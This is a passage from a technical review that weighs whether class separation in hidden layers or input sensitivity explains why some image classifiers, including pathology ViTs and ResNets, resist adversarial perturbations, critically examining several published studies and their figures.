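On that reading, the networks classified between 55% and 58% of tiles correctly before the attack, and misclassified all of those tiles at ε = 0.1. ResNet's slightly better figures would then mean only that it had fewer correct tiles to lose. At ε = 0.0015, AutoAttack would have changed the predictions for about 89% of ResNet's correct tiles, 98% of BiT's and 24% of the ViT's. Whatever protected the ViT meant that an attacker needed a larger perturbation, but it didn't stop attacks that used one. The fixed noise pattern that Wang and colleagues computed for pathology ViTs, at 20 grey levels, is consistent with this.

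The BiT results make it less likely that size or pretraining protected the ViT, since BiT was larger and had more pretraining than ResNet but was easier to attack with FAB and AutoAttack. Square, however, succeeded less often against BiT than against ResNet at all three small budgets.

AdvDrop's strength scale runs from 20 to 60 and is unrelated to ε. The attack changed the classification of 56% to 69% of ResNet's tiles and 45% to 62% of the ViT's, a much smaller difference than under the noise attacks. If wide separation between classes protected the ViT in general, it should have helped more here, although removing detail may change the image more than noise of half a grey level does.

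Adversarial training mattered at least as much as architecture. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained networks on PGD images at ε = 0.0015, and PGD's success rate at that strength fell from 50.2% to 6.7% for ResNet and from 14.4% to 3.8% for the ViT. The adversarially trained ResNet was thus harder to attack than the ViT without adversarial training. On kidney slides, it also kept a higher AUROC under attack than the adversarially trained ViT. Using separate normalisation for clean and attacked images did not help further. The protection did not extend to AdvDrop, which after adversarial training still changed the predictions on 69% to 76% of tiles for ResNet and 58% to 64% for the ViT.

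### What the hidden layers looked like

To explain the ViT's advantage, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues reduced the representations in a deep layer of each network to two rescaled principal components, then measured the distances to and between class centres. Their published plots show the 150 tiles with the highest scores, before and after an attack.

On clean images, the ViT's tiles lay closer to their class centres than ResNet's, and the centres lay further apart, in both the kidney and the stomach tasks. Under attack, ResNet's groups broke up more than the ViT's. The main article reports only the direction of these differences, and the distances are in a supplementary table. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that the ViT's robustness is "associated with" better separation and a more stable focus within the image. This wording is more careful than the abstract's, which presents the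 finding as one at "a mechanistic level".

The evidence for a more stable focus comes from Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that most influence a score. On clean tiles, ResNet tended to rely on one region and the ViT on several. Attacks spread ResNet's heat map over larger and possibly irrelevant areas, while the ViT's did not visibly change.

The plots of the hidden layers are weaker evidence than the success rates, because they show only two principal components and ResNet may have separated the subtypes along other directions. Its equal AUROC on clean slides suggests that its final classifier could distinguish the subtypes, at least after averaging over each slide's tiles.

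Choosing the highest-scoring tiles is also a problem because they score highly by lying well inside their class, and so have the widest margins. But the success rates come from 450 random tiles, many of which probably lay near a boundary. The 150 most typical tiles could stay in tidy groups even if an attack changed the predicted class of a large share of the rest.

### Why the association falls short of an explanation

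The hidden-layer comparison covers two networks. They differ in separation and resistance, but also in how they process the image, how many features they have and how they were pretrained. With only two networks, any two properties that differ between them will be related in the predicted direction half the time by chance. The stomach task repeats the comparison on new images but with the same two architectures, so it adds less evidence than a second pair of networks would.

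The published comparison covers only the undefended ResNet and ViT. Including BiT and the adversarially trained networks would have helped test the explanation. If separation explains resistance, BiT's classes should overlap at least as much as ResNet's, and the adversarially trained ResNet's classes should be far apart. Studies of ordinary photographs have looked at larger sets of networks. For example, Cagatan (2025) analysed distances within and between classes in self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images, and ran regressions on their loss of performance under attack. Later comparisons of CNNs and ViTs on medical images have not all favoured the ViT.

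Comparing individual tiles would test this view more directly. For each tile, one could measure the feature margin on the clean image and find the smallest perturbation budget at which an attack changes the prediction. If separation explains resistance, tiles with wider margins should need larger budgets within each network, and tiles with the same relative margin should need about the same budget in the ResNet as in the ViT. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues report only averages over tiles, which cannot show whether the tiles that resisted attack were the well-separated ones.

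They also report that the gradients they used to build attacks were consistently smaller in the ViT than in ResNet, which points to a different explanation. The noise lined up with the patch borders in the ViT but had no clear spatial pattern in ResNet. They infer that the ViT's features contain less low-level information, such as lines and edges, and so react less to fine-grained noise. If so, the ViT resists attack because its representation moves less, which is also why its classes stay clearly grouped under attack. The sixfold larger budget an attacker needs could mean that the ViT has the same margins as ResNet and a sixth of the sensitivity, or the same sensitivity and margins six times as wide.

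Small gradients don't settle the matter either, because they can themselves result from good separation. With a linear final classifier, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓL = Jᵀ Wᵀ (p − y).

J is the matrix of derivatives of the representation h with respect to the pixels, and W holds the final classifier's weights. The vector p lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. J measures how sensitive h is to the pixels, but p − y is close to zero whenever the network is confident and correct, which is more common when the classes are well separated. A network could therefore have small gradients because its representation hardly responds to the pixels or because its clean predictions are very confident. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring how far h moves under attack and comparing that movement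 with the margin. The view that sensitivity determines resistance starts from this comparison.

### Testing a network on a class it has never seen

Work on ordinary photographs and pictures of clothing has looked for the same relation by comparing classes within a single network. In *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences* (2022; preprint 2019), Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas use a test they call Raw Zero-Shot. They remove one class from the training data, train a network on the rest, and then show it images of the missing class, repeating this for every class in the dataset. The network can only score these images against the classes it was trained on. In their illustration, a network trained without giant pandas might score a panda image as 60% "bear" and 39% "zebra".

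Their reasoning is that a network with good general features should describe all pandas in much the same way. The Davies–Bouldin Metric measures this as

DBM = √( average over images of ‖z − G‖² ),

where z is the list of output probabilities for one image of the missing class and G is the average of these lists. A low value means a tight cluster. Because the metric ignores the distance to other classes, it tests only the "tight groups" half of the separation view. It also uses the network's outputs and not a hidden layer. Kotyan and colleagues note that any layer could serve in principle, and chose the last because it is usually a reasonable summary of what the network has learned.

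A tight cluster in the outputs can also come from low confidence. Suppose a network labels half of the panda images "bear" and the other half "zebra". If it always gives its chosen label a probability of 100%, the metric is 0.71. If it gives its chosen label 60% and the other 40%, the metric is 0.14, although every decision is the same.

The second measure, the Amalgam Metric, compares the summed outputs for the missing class with those of a network trained on all the classes, after removing that class's own score. In the preprint, a lower value means a better description of the missing class, while in the journal version a higher value is a sign that the network relies on features specific to one class.

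Kotyan and colleagues tested 12 networks: two on small pictures of clothing, eight on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and two on larger photographs. Each dataset had ten classes. They attacked ordinary versions of these networks, trained on all ten classes, with DeepFool, NewtonFool, a one-step gradient attack and two iterative ones, including PGD. For each network and attack, they calculated the correlation across the ten classes between a class's score on the metric and the average size of the changes the attack made to its images.

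All 60 correlations for the Davies–Bouldin Metric are negative, ranging from −0.02 to −0.76. Classes that formed tighter clusters tended to receive larger changes, as the separation view predicts. Kotyan and colleagues describe the correlations as high, with generally low p-values. However, only 11 of the 60 have a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about three, and five of the 11 come from one network, WideResNet. The 60 results are also far from independent, because the five attacks on a network share the same ten metric scores, and the two iterative attacks gave almost identical results.

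The size of an attack's change to an image is an uncertain measure of resistance. DeepFool is designed to stop just across the boundary, so the size of its changes roughly estimates the input margin. PGD can keep using its budget after the prediction has changed, so its changes may be larger than needed. Only one of the 12 DeepFool correlations has a p-value below 0.05.

The table uses the same data to compare whole networks, listing the eight CIFAR-10 networks from the tightest clusters to the loosest. Sizes are Euclidean lengths in grey levels.

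| Network | Average DBM | Size of PGD change | Size of DeepFool change | Correlation across classes, PGD | Correlation across classes, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 0.43 | 371 | 258 | −0.49 | −0.39 |
| LeNet | 0.54 | 357 | 132 | −0.66 | −0.51 |
| WideResNet | 0.58 | 208 | 613 | −0.75 | −0.68 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 160 | 478 | −0.49 | −0.16 |
| VGG | 0.61 | 330 | 652 | −0.20 | −0.52 |
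| Network in Network | 0.63 | 217 | 493 | −0.57 | −0.42 |
| AllConv | 0.64 | 274 | 487 | −0.54 | −0.10 |
| ResNet | 0.64 | 165 | 459 | −0.76 | −0.47 |

CapsNet and LeNet, which had the tightest clusters, received the largest changes under PGD but the smallest under DeepFool. Across the eight networks, the correlation between the metric and the size of the change is −0.67 for PGD and +0.62 for DeepFool. Neither correlation is reliable with only eight networks, and the attacks didn't succeed equally often on every network. But DeepFool, whose changes come closer to measuring the input margin, gives the opposite of what the separation view predicts. CapsNet's ranking is also uncertain, because the journal version gives its metric as 0.43 in one table and 0.10 in another.

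The Amalgam Metric correlates more strongly with the size of the changes. Of its 60 correlations, 55 are positive and 36 have a p-value below 0.05. The preprint treats lower scores as better, and on that reading the classes a network represented worst tended to receive the largest changes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better representation resists attack. The figures are also inconsistent, because the journal version revised the Amalgam scores for the CIFAR-10 networks, for example from 474 to 116 for LeNet, but prints the same correlations as the preprint.

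Kotyan and colleagues did not control for other differences between the classes. Some classes closely resemble another, as cats resemble dogs, which could affect both how a network represents them when they are left out of training and how easily an attack changes them when they are included. Brightness may matter too. A black pixel cannot get darker and a white one cannot get lighter, so attacks make smaller changes to images in classes with many such pixels, whatever the network has learned. The metric also comes from a network that was not trained on the class, while the attack is on a different network that was.

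Kotyan and colleagues also measured how six defences affected the clusters on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered the metric in seven of the eight networks, for example from 0.63 to 0.43 in ResNet, although the fall in VGG was small enough to be chance. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give the true class a probability somewhat below 100%, also lowered it in seven. The other four, which they regard as weaker defences, had little effect on most networks. They attacked only the undefended networks, so they did not measure how much resistance each defence added, and the lower values are limited evidence that robust networks form tighter clusters. Label smoothing also makes outputs less confident by design, and adversarial training often does too, so either could lower the metric without making a network's description of the unknown class any more consistent.

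## The view that sensitivity to small input changes decides, not separation

The rival view is that networks differ in resistance mainly because they differ in sensitivity to small input changes, not in how well they separate the classes. The idea is nearly as old as research on adversarial examples. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount that Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples, calculated upper limits on how much a network could amplify a change and found them particularly large. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the mathematics, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) describe this amplification as a property that governs robustness.

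### Dividing the margin by the sensitivity

A short calculation makes the argument exact. Let L be the smallest number for which

‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

holds for every image x and every change δ. Mathematicians call L the Lipschitz constant of h.

The diagnosis can't change if the representation moves by less than its feature margin m. An attack of size ‖δ‖ moves the representation by at most L · ‖δ‖, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the map from image to representation, so no attack smaller than m/L can change the diagnosis. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this result to certify images, that is, to prove that no attack below a stated size can succeed.

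The result holds for any measure of the size of a change, as long as L is defined with the same one. The table compares two imaginary models, with ε as the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature margin m of a typical image | 4 | 1 |
| Sensitivity L | 1,000 | 50 |
| Guaranteed safe budget m/L | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| The same budget in grey levels | 1.0 | 5.1 |

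Model A separates the classes far better. If each class has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both models and the boundary lies halfway between the centres, the Fisher ratio is 128 for Model A and 8 for Model B. But Model B's guarantee is five times as large. An attack with ε = 0.01 could move Model A's representations by up to 10 and Model B's by up to 0.5. If the attack reached those limits, Model A would misclassify virtually every image and Model B about 16%.

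Rescaling the features doesn't affect the guarantee. Multiplying Model A's representations by 10 raises its margin to 40 and its sensitivity to 10,000, so the ratio stays at 0.004. The ratio is in units of the image, not the hidden layer, so it can be used to compare a CNN with 2,048 features to a ViT with 768.

The Fisher ratio doesn't depend on scale either, but it divides by the spread among different patients' images rather than by L, the response to a small change in one patient's image. A network can give very similar representations to all its malignant images and still respond strongly to noise in any one of them.

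Sensitivity alone doesn't decide the outcome either. A network that gives every image the same scores has an L of 0, so no attack can change its answer, but it is useless for diagnosis. Brau and colleagues add that a network built to have an L of 1 offers guarantees close to zero unless training also widens its margins. Separation therefore still matters, although the calculation shows that it can't be used alone to judge resistance.

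### Why the bound is only a guarantee

A larger guarantee does not prove greater resistance, because m/L is only a lower limit on the input margin, and the true margin can be much larger. L measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction at the most sensitive of all possible inputs. Near a particular image, the representation may respond far less, or it may move mostly parallel to the boundary rather than towards it. Suppose that Model A's representation moves by at most 40 per unit of input change near one image. That image would withstand any attack smaller than 4/40 = 0.1, five times Model B's guarantee.

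Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the size of this gap in an undefended convolutional network. The L they calculated was about 40 times the highest sensitivity they could find anywhere. Using the sensitivity around each image instead of the overall maximum would have improved the guarantee by only another 13%, and the smallest successful attacks they found were 1.8 times the size of that improved guarantee. The smallest known attack was therefore about 80 times the guaranteed size. The 13% and 1.8 figures are rough because the searches behind them may have missed steeper points or smaller attacks, but most of the gap came from overestimating L.

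Knowing L exactly would not remove the gap entirely. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the corresponding guarantee for output scores cannot be improved using the margin and L alone, because for some functions with that margin and L, an attack reaches the boundary exactly at the limit.

### Why L is hard to compute

Finding L means finding where the whole network is steepest. A network that sets negative values to zero is made of many linear pieces, each with its own slope, and the number of pieces can grow rapidly with the number of layers and inputs. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even with two layers, so no method can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo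 and colleagues, 2025) extended this to other ways of measuring distance, including the largest change to any pixel. With three layers, even estimating L to within a fixed factor is NP-hard.

Developers can instead calculate an upper limit on L by multiplying the values for all the layers, because the combined L of two successive layers is at most the product of their separate values. This product is accurate only if the direction each layer amplifies most is also the one the next layer amplifies most. Scaman and Virmaux considered an idealised network in which each layer strongly amplifies one random direction. The product then overestimates L by a factor of about π for every non-linear step, or nearly 100 for five linear layers.

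Sensitivity is even harder to bound for transformers. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its sensitivity has no upper limit if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a finite L exists for real images, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified budgets comparable to those of CNNs. Calculating m/L is therefore not a practical way to find out why the ViT in the kidney study resisted attack better than ResNet50.

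A developer can also design every layer so that L is at most 1. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary ResNet on one small photograph from CIFAR-10. The ResNet's top score led the runner-up by 10.2, but an attack erased that lead with a change of Euclidean length 0.07. The other network was guaranteed to keep its classification under any change shorter than 0.24, although by their formula this corresponds to a lead of only about 0.34. The network with the much larger lead was therefore fooled by a much smaller change than the other was guaranteed to withstand. This is a single image, and the leads are measured in the output scores, not the hidden layer.

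### Near-perfect separation without resistance

Neural collapse allows a more direct test, because it brings the classes close to the greatest separation possible. Papyan and colleagues trained networks well past the point at which they classified every training image correctly, and observed four changes in the penultimate layer:

- The representations of each class converged on the class centre.
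- The centres became equally distant from the overall average, with equal angles between them that were as wide as possible.
- The final classifier's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's centre.
- The network's prediction became simply the class with the nearest centre.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class centres approaches −1/(C − 1). Two centres end up in opposite directions, three at 120° to each other, and ten at about 96°. This arrangement is called a simplex.

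Su and colleagues found that networks with standard training reached neural collapse on clean training images, as expected, yet a PGD attack reduced their accuracy on those images to 0%. If separation explains resistance, such networks should be hard to attack, and Papyan and colleagues had suggested that neural collapse helps networks resist attack. Su and colleagues tested two CNNs, a ResNet18 and a VGG11, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on ten classes of larger photographs. They trained each network for 400 passes through the data and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at 8 grey levels.

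Random noise of similar strength hardly changed the arrangement of representations. But the attack moved them close to the centre of another class, even though an untargeted attack only has to lower the true class's score.

The geometry gives a minimum for the sensitivity, L. Suppose ten class centres each lie at a distance of 1 from the overall average. The centres are then 1.49 apart, so an image at its class centre has a feature margin of half that, or 0.75. The attack crossed that distance by changing each pixel by at most 8/255, or 0.031, so L must be at least 0.75/0.031, or about 24. Collapse fixes the margin relative to the distance between centres but sets no upper limit on L.

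Su and colleagues got a different result with adversarial training, in which they trained networks on attacked images until the networks classified all of them correctly. The clean and attacked training images both collapsed around the same class centres, though the attacked images were packed more loosely. A classifier that chose the nearest centre was also robust in these networks.

Collapse is not the only route to robustness, however. Su and colleagues also used TRADES, a training method that minimises

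loss on the clean image + β · (difference between the outputs for the clean and attacked images),

with β = 6. Both parts of this loss approached zero, and the networks fitted the attacked training images about as well as those with adversarial training. But their measures of collapse were roughly ten times as high, where higher means less collapsed, and their centres didn't form a simplex. The second part of the loss directly penalises sensitivity in the outputs, so this result fits the sensitivity view well.

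For training images, then, neural collapse on clean data is neither sufficient nor necessary for resistance. The evidence that it isn't sufficient is stronger, because networks with almost ideal separation failed completely. The TRADES networks are evidence only that resistance doesn't require extreme separation, since their classes were still separate enough for them to classify their training images correctly.

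Collapse is weaker on new images, and Su and colleagues found that it was even weaker on test images in the robust networks than in the standard ones. The robust networks were nevertheless more resistant to attack, although their accuracy on attacked test images was below 40%.

None of these networks classified medical images. The attack budget of 8 grey levels is more than 20 times the largest in the main kidney comparison, if the kidney budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1. At budgets that defeat every undefended network, better separation can't produce better accuracy, but it might still matter for much smaller attacks. The results are also for the penultimate layer, and attacked images kept more of their class structure in earlier layers.

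### Matching one medical image's representation to another's

Evidence that medical ViTs can be very sensitive comes from Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*. Most attacks aim at the final scores. Theirs aims at the hidden layer. It starts with an image x₀ and a target image x_t with a different diagnosis, then adjusts the pixels of x₀ to minimise

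½ · ‖h(x₀ + δ) − h(x_t)‖².

Like PGD, the procedure projects the pixels back into the perturbation budget after every step. It needs white-box access but does not use the final classifier.

The experiments used two models. MIL-VT, a ViT for retinal photographs, produces one representation from its class token and another by combining its patch tokens. It was tested on APTOS2019, which has five grades of diabetic eye disease, and on RFMiD2020, where the task was to distinguish normal from diseased eyes. MedViT-L, which combines convolution with attention, classified blood cells from bloodMNIST and skin lesions from dermaMNIST. A match counted as successful if the model assigned the altered image the target's true class. The perturbation budget was 0.02 for the retinal images and 0.10 for the others.

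| Images | Representation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after matching | Successful matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 | MIL-VT, class token | 81.3% | 6.0% | 76.4% |
| APTOS2019 | MIL-VT, patches | 81.3% | 5.0% | 73.9% |
| RFMiD2020 | MIL-VT, class token | 87.2% | 26.5% | 73.5% |
| RFMiD2020 | MIL-VT, patches | 87.2% | 27.0% | 73.0% |
| bloodMNIST | MedViT-L | 91.1% | 17.8% | 85.5% |
| dermaMNIST | MedViT-L | 74.3% | 51.5% | 73.5% |

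On the retinal images, raising the budget fivefold to 0.10 made almost no difference. The similarity scores Shams and colleagues report imply a typical change of about 2 grey levels per pixel for retinal images and about half a grey level for the other two sets. They relied on similarity scores and on looking at the images to judge the changes unnoticeable, and they report no test with doctors.

The altered representations were much closer to the target than to the original. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. On APTOS2019, it averaged 0.84 with the target and 0.34 with the original. The averages were 0.77 and 0.37 on RFMiD2020, 0.93 and 0.20 on bloodMNIST, and 0.87 and 0.28 on dermaMNIST. Even an attack that matched the target perfectly would not always succeed by the paper's definition, because the model sometimes misdiagnoses the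 target image itself.

The skin results need caution because accuracy and the rate of successful matches on dermaMNIST add up to 125%. They should total no more than 100%, since an altered image that receives the target's diagnosis can't also keep its original diagnosis. The total on bloodMNIST is also slightly over 100%. Either the two figures cover different images or some targets shared the original image's diagnosis. Accuracy on dermaMNIST also fell by only 22.8 percentage points, although the abstract's example is a reduction of over 60%.

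The retinal experiments show that a small change to the input can move a representation about as far as the distance between the representations of two patients with different diagnoses. Shams and colleagues conclude that these representations are not semantically meaningful, which goes further than the results, since the clean accuracies show that the representations of ordinary images carry diagnostic information. The experiments include neither a CNN nor a measure of class separation, so they don't contradict the finding that the kidney ViT was harder to attack than ResNet50.

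Shams and colleagues also added random noise to the images and found that it changed the diagnosis of altered images much more readily than that of unaltered ones, which they propose as a way of detecting the attack. If an altered image has nearly the same representation as its target, the two have nearly the same feature margin. A difference in how easily noise changes their diagnoses would then have to come from sensitivity. The paper gives no detection rates, so the size of this effect is unknown. If a network were equally sensitive to changes in all images, ranking them by feature margin would also rank them by input margin, a property known as margin consistency.

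### Interference between concepts that share dimensions

Neither the bound nor the matching attack explains why networks are so sensitive. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) propose one cause in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which they first described in a 2025 preprint. They use "feature" to mean a concept that the network represents as a direction in the hidden layer, not a single number in the representation. A network that needs more concepts than it has dimensions can't place all the directions at right angles, so it has to let them overlap, which is called superposition. Strengthening one concept then changes the readings of others.

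In a simple example, a network has seven classes and takes one input number per class, which measures the evidence for that class. The network assigns each class a direction of length 1, multiplies each direction by its class's input, and adds the results. Each class's score is the component of this sum along that class's direction. An image has evidence of 1 for its own class and 0 for the rest. The directions can all be at right angles in seven dimensions, but in two dimensions the best arrangement spaces them evenly around a circle. The table gives the margin to a neighbouring class, with input changes measured by Euclidean length.

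| | Seven dimensions | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature margin m | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Sensitivity L | 1 | 1.87 |
| Smallest successful change m/L | 0.71 | 0.23 |

In seven dimensions, the prediction changes only when the evidence for another class equals the evidence for the original one, so the correct answer changes too. In two dimensions, the directions overlap, so the effects of small changes to all seven inputs add up, and an attacker can change the prediction while the original class still has by far the most evidence. The bound m/L is exact here, and interference lowers it by both narrowing the margin m and raising the sensitivity L. Separation and sensitivity are therefore not always independent causes.

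Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a similar task, where the correct class was the one with the most total evidence. The input changes that PGD found closely matched those their theory predicts, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded. With only two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% when the networks' arrangements of directions had little similarity to 98% when they were nearly identical.

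They then trained ViTs on ordinary photographs, with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the final classifier. For each attack, they calculated which other classes' scores should rise or fall because of overlapping directions, and compared this with the effect of the actual pixel changes. The table shows the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 2 grey levels.

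| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Interference predicted the form of the attacks well when the bottleneck was tight. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. A ResNet-50 and a third type of network showed the same trend. The trend also appeared in ViTs without a bottleneck when stronger regularisation, which keeps the weights small, concentrated the representations in fewer dimensions.

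Widening the bottleneck cut the overlap between classes by four-fifths but raised accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with clean accuracy, from 50.2% to 77.2%, and Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability to attack is therefore not just a sign of a weak network. The same figures imply that overlap in the last layer was not the main reason these ViTs were vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and attacks may exploit other weaknesses when there is little superposition.

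In medical classifiers, interference is unlikely to be a problem in the last layer, because three kidney cancer subtypes fit easily into the 768 or 2,048 dimensions of the networks in the kidney study. Any serious interference would more likely involve the many visual concepts that a network uses to recognise a subtype, such as the shape of nuclei or the texture of tissue. Stevinson and colleagues made only a preliminary attempt to study such unlabelled concepts.

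### Separation measured under attack

Supporters of the separation view have a good reply to much of this evidence, which mostly concerns separation on clean images. Separation measured on attacked images already includes sensitivity, because a representation that moves a long way ends up far from its own class. This measure correctly ranks Su and colleagues' adversarially trained networks above their standard ones, since only the adversarially trained networks kept their class structure under attack. The undefended network of Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues likewise went from the best Fisher ratio on clean images to the worst on attacked ones, and the kidney ViT's groups held together better under attack than ResNet50's.

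The separation view was attractive because a developer could judge a network from clean images. Measuring separation on attacked images requires running the attack, after which the developer can simply count the wrong diagnoses. The explanation also comes close to restating the result, because saying that a network resists attack because its attacked images stay in the right groups adds little to saying that it still classifies them correctly. A good separation score under attack can still mislead if the attack has swapped the classes, unless the researcher also applies a fixed readout.

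Measuring separation under attack is more useful at budgets too small to change many diagnoses. In the one-dimensional example, with malignant images centred on 4 and a boundary at 2, suppose an attack of one grey level moves every malignant image down by 0.5. Accuracy on those images falls only from 97.7% to 93.3%, but the average image loses a quarter of its distance from the boundary. If the movement grows in proportion to the budget, four grey levels will bring the average malignant image to the boundary. The movement may not grow proportionally in a deep network, so the researcher would have to check the prediction with attacks at larger budgets.

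## The view that hidden features predict vulnerability under stated conditions

Class separation and the Lipschitz constant L each describe a whole network, but the hidden layer can also be used to rank individual images within one network by how easily an attacker could change their predictions. An image's input margin is the smallest change to the image that changes the prediction, and estimating it requires attacking the image. Its feature margin is its distance from the decision boundary in the hidden layer, which takes almost no extra computation to find. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if the two margins rank images in the same order. A margin-consistent classifier could therefore use the feature margin to flag a fragile diagnosis as soon as it makes one.

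This claim requires only that the two rankings agree, which a researcher has to check for each network. It can hold even when the gaps between classes are narrow and sensitivity is high.

### Logit margins and rank correlation

Ngnawé and colleagues mostly use a simpler quantity than the feature margin. Researchers often call a network's output scores logits, and the logit margin is the highest score minus the second highest:

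d_out(x) = z_i − max over j ≠ i of z_j,

where i is the predicted class. The feature margin divides each difference in scores by ‖w_i − w_j‖, the distance between the two classes' weights. If this distance has the same value C for every pair of classes, the feature margin is d_out/C, and the two margins rank images identically.

A network with two classes always meets this condition, because it has only one pair of classes. With more classes, the two margins can rank images differently. Suppose one image has a logit margin of 2 over its closest rival class, and the weight vectors of the two classes are 1 apart. A second image has a logit margin of 3, with weight vectors 3 apart. Dividing each logit margin by the distance between the weights gives feature margins of 2 and 1, so the second image has the larger logit margin but the smaller feature margin. The difference was small in practice.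 Across 26 networks, replacing the logit margin with the exact feature margin changed the agreement with input margins by at most 0.04.

Ngnawé and colleagues measure this agreement with the Kendall rank correlation, τ. It compares every possible pair of images:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

A Kendall's τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they have no overall agreement, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Four images form six pairs, so a single reversed pair gives τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.75 means 87.5% of pairs are in the same order.

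### Why the order has to match

An image is vulnerable at budget ε if its input margin is ε or less, and resistant otherwise. Ngnawé and colleagues proved that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for the logit margin to separate vulnerable from resistant images perfectly at every budget. Each budget has its own threshold, λ, and the classifier flags images as vulnerable if their logit margin is λ or less.

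Two images ranked in opposite orders show why consistency is necessary.

| | Input margin (grey levels) | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Image P | 6 | 1 |
| Image Q | 3 | 2 |

At a budget of 4 grey levels, an attacker can change the diagnosis of Q but not of P. The threshold must be at least 2 to flag Q, but any threshold that high also flags P.

Now suppose no pair is reversed. For any budget, take the vulnerable image with the largest input margin and set λ to its logit margin. Every other vulnerable image has an input margin no larger than this one's, so its logit margin is at most λ and the threshold flags it. Every resistant image has a larger input margin, and therefore a logit margin above λ.

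A reversed pair matters only at some budgets. At 2 grey levels P and Q are both resistant, and at 7 both are vulnerable, so their order makes no difference at either budget. A hospital concerned about a single budget therefore does not need full consistency, only that every vulnerable image rank below every resistant one at that budget.

### Results on adversarially trained networks

No real network is perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how consistent 32 adversarially trained networks were. Nineteen classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, and the other 13 classified those from CIFAR-100. Most of the networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained networks.

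To estimate the input margins of the 10,000 test images in each dataset, they ran FAB, the minimum-distance attack from the kidney study, with no budget limit. Croce and Hein explain in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) that FAB approximates the nearby decision boundary as a flat surface and steps towards it while staying close to the original image. After crossing the boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues, keeping the smallest change that worked. One run covers every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each. This gives only an upper limit on the input margin, because FAB may miss a smaller change.

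Ngnawé and colleagues checked the margins by using them to calculate robust accuracy under perturbations of up to 8 grey levels and comparing it with AutoAttack's result. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This supports using the margins to estimate overall robust accuracy at that perturbation size, but does not show that the margin of each image is accurate.

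In 30 of the 32 networks, the logit margins correlated well with the input margins, with coefficients of 0.68 to 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 to 0.85 on CIFAR-100, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 0.86. At 8 grey levels, a randomly chosen vulnerable image had a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen resistant one 93% to 98% of the time (the AUROC). A threshold that caught 95% of vulnerable images also flagged 12% to 33% of resistant ones.

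The table compares a typical network with the two exceptions, all on CIFAR-10. MMA and DyART are the training methods behind the exceptions.

| Training and score | Kendall τ | AUROC | Resistant images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of vulnerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, logit margin | 0.75 | 0.954 | 23.2% |
| MMA, logit margin | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% |
| MMA, learned score | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51.1% |
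| DyART, logit margin | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% |
| DyART, learned score | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33.0% |

Even the typical network would flag many images. If 500 of 1,000 images were vulnerable, it would flag 475 of them and 116 of the other 500.

The results also held on larger photographs, though on only 1,000 images and at 4 grey levels. Five networks had correlations of 0.63 to 0.78, with the only ViT the lowest. But three transformers of another design had correlations of 0.71 to 0.81 on the small photographs, so there is little reason to think transformers are generally less consistent.

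### The two exceptions

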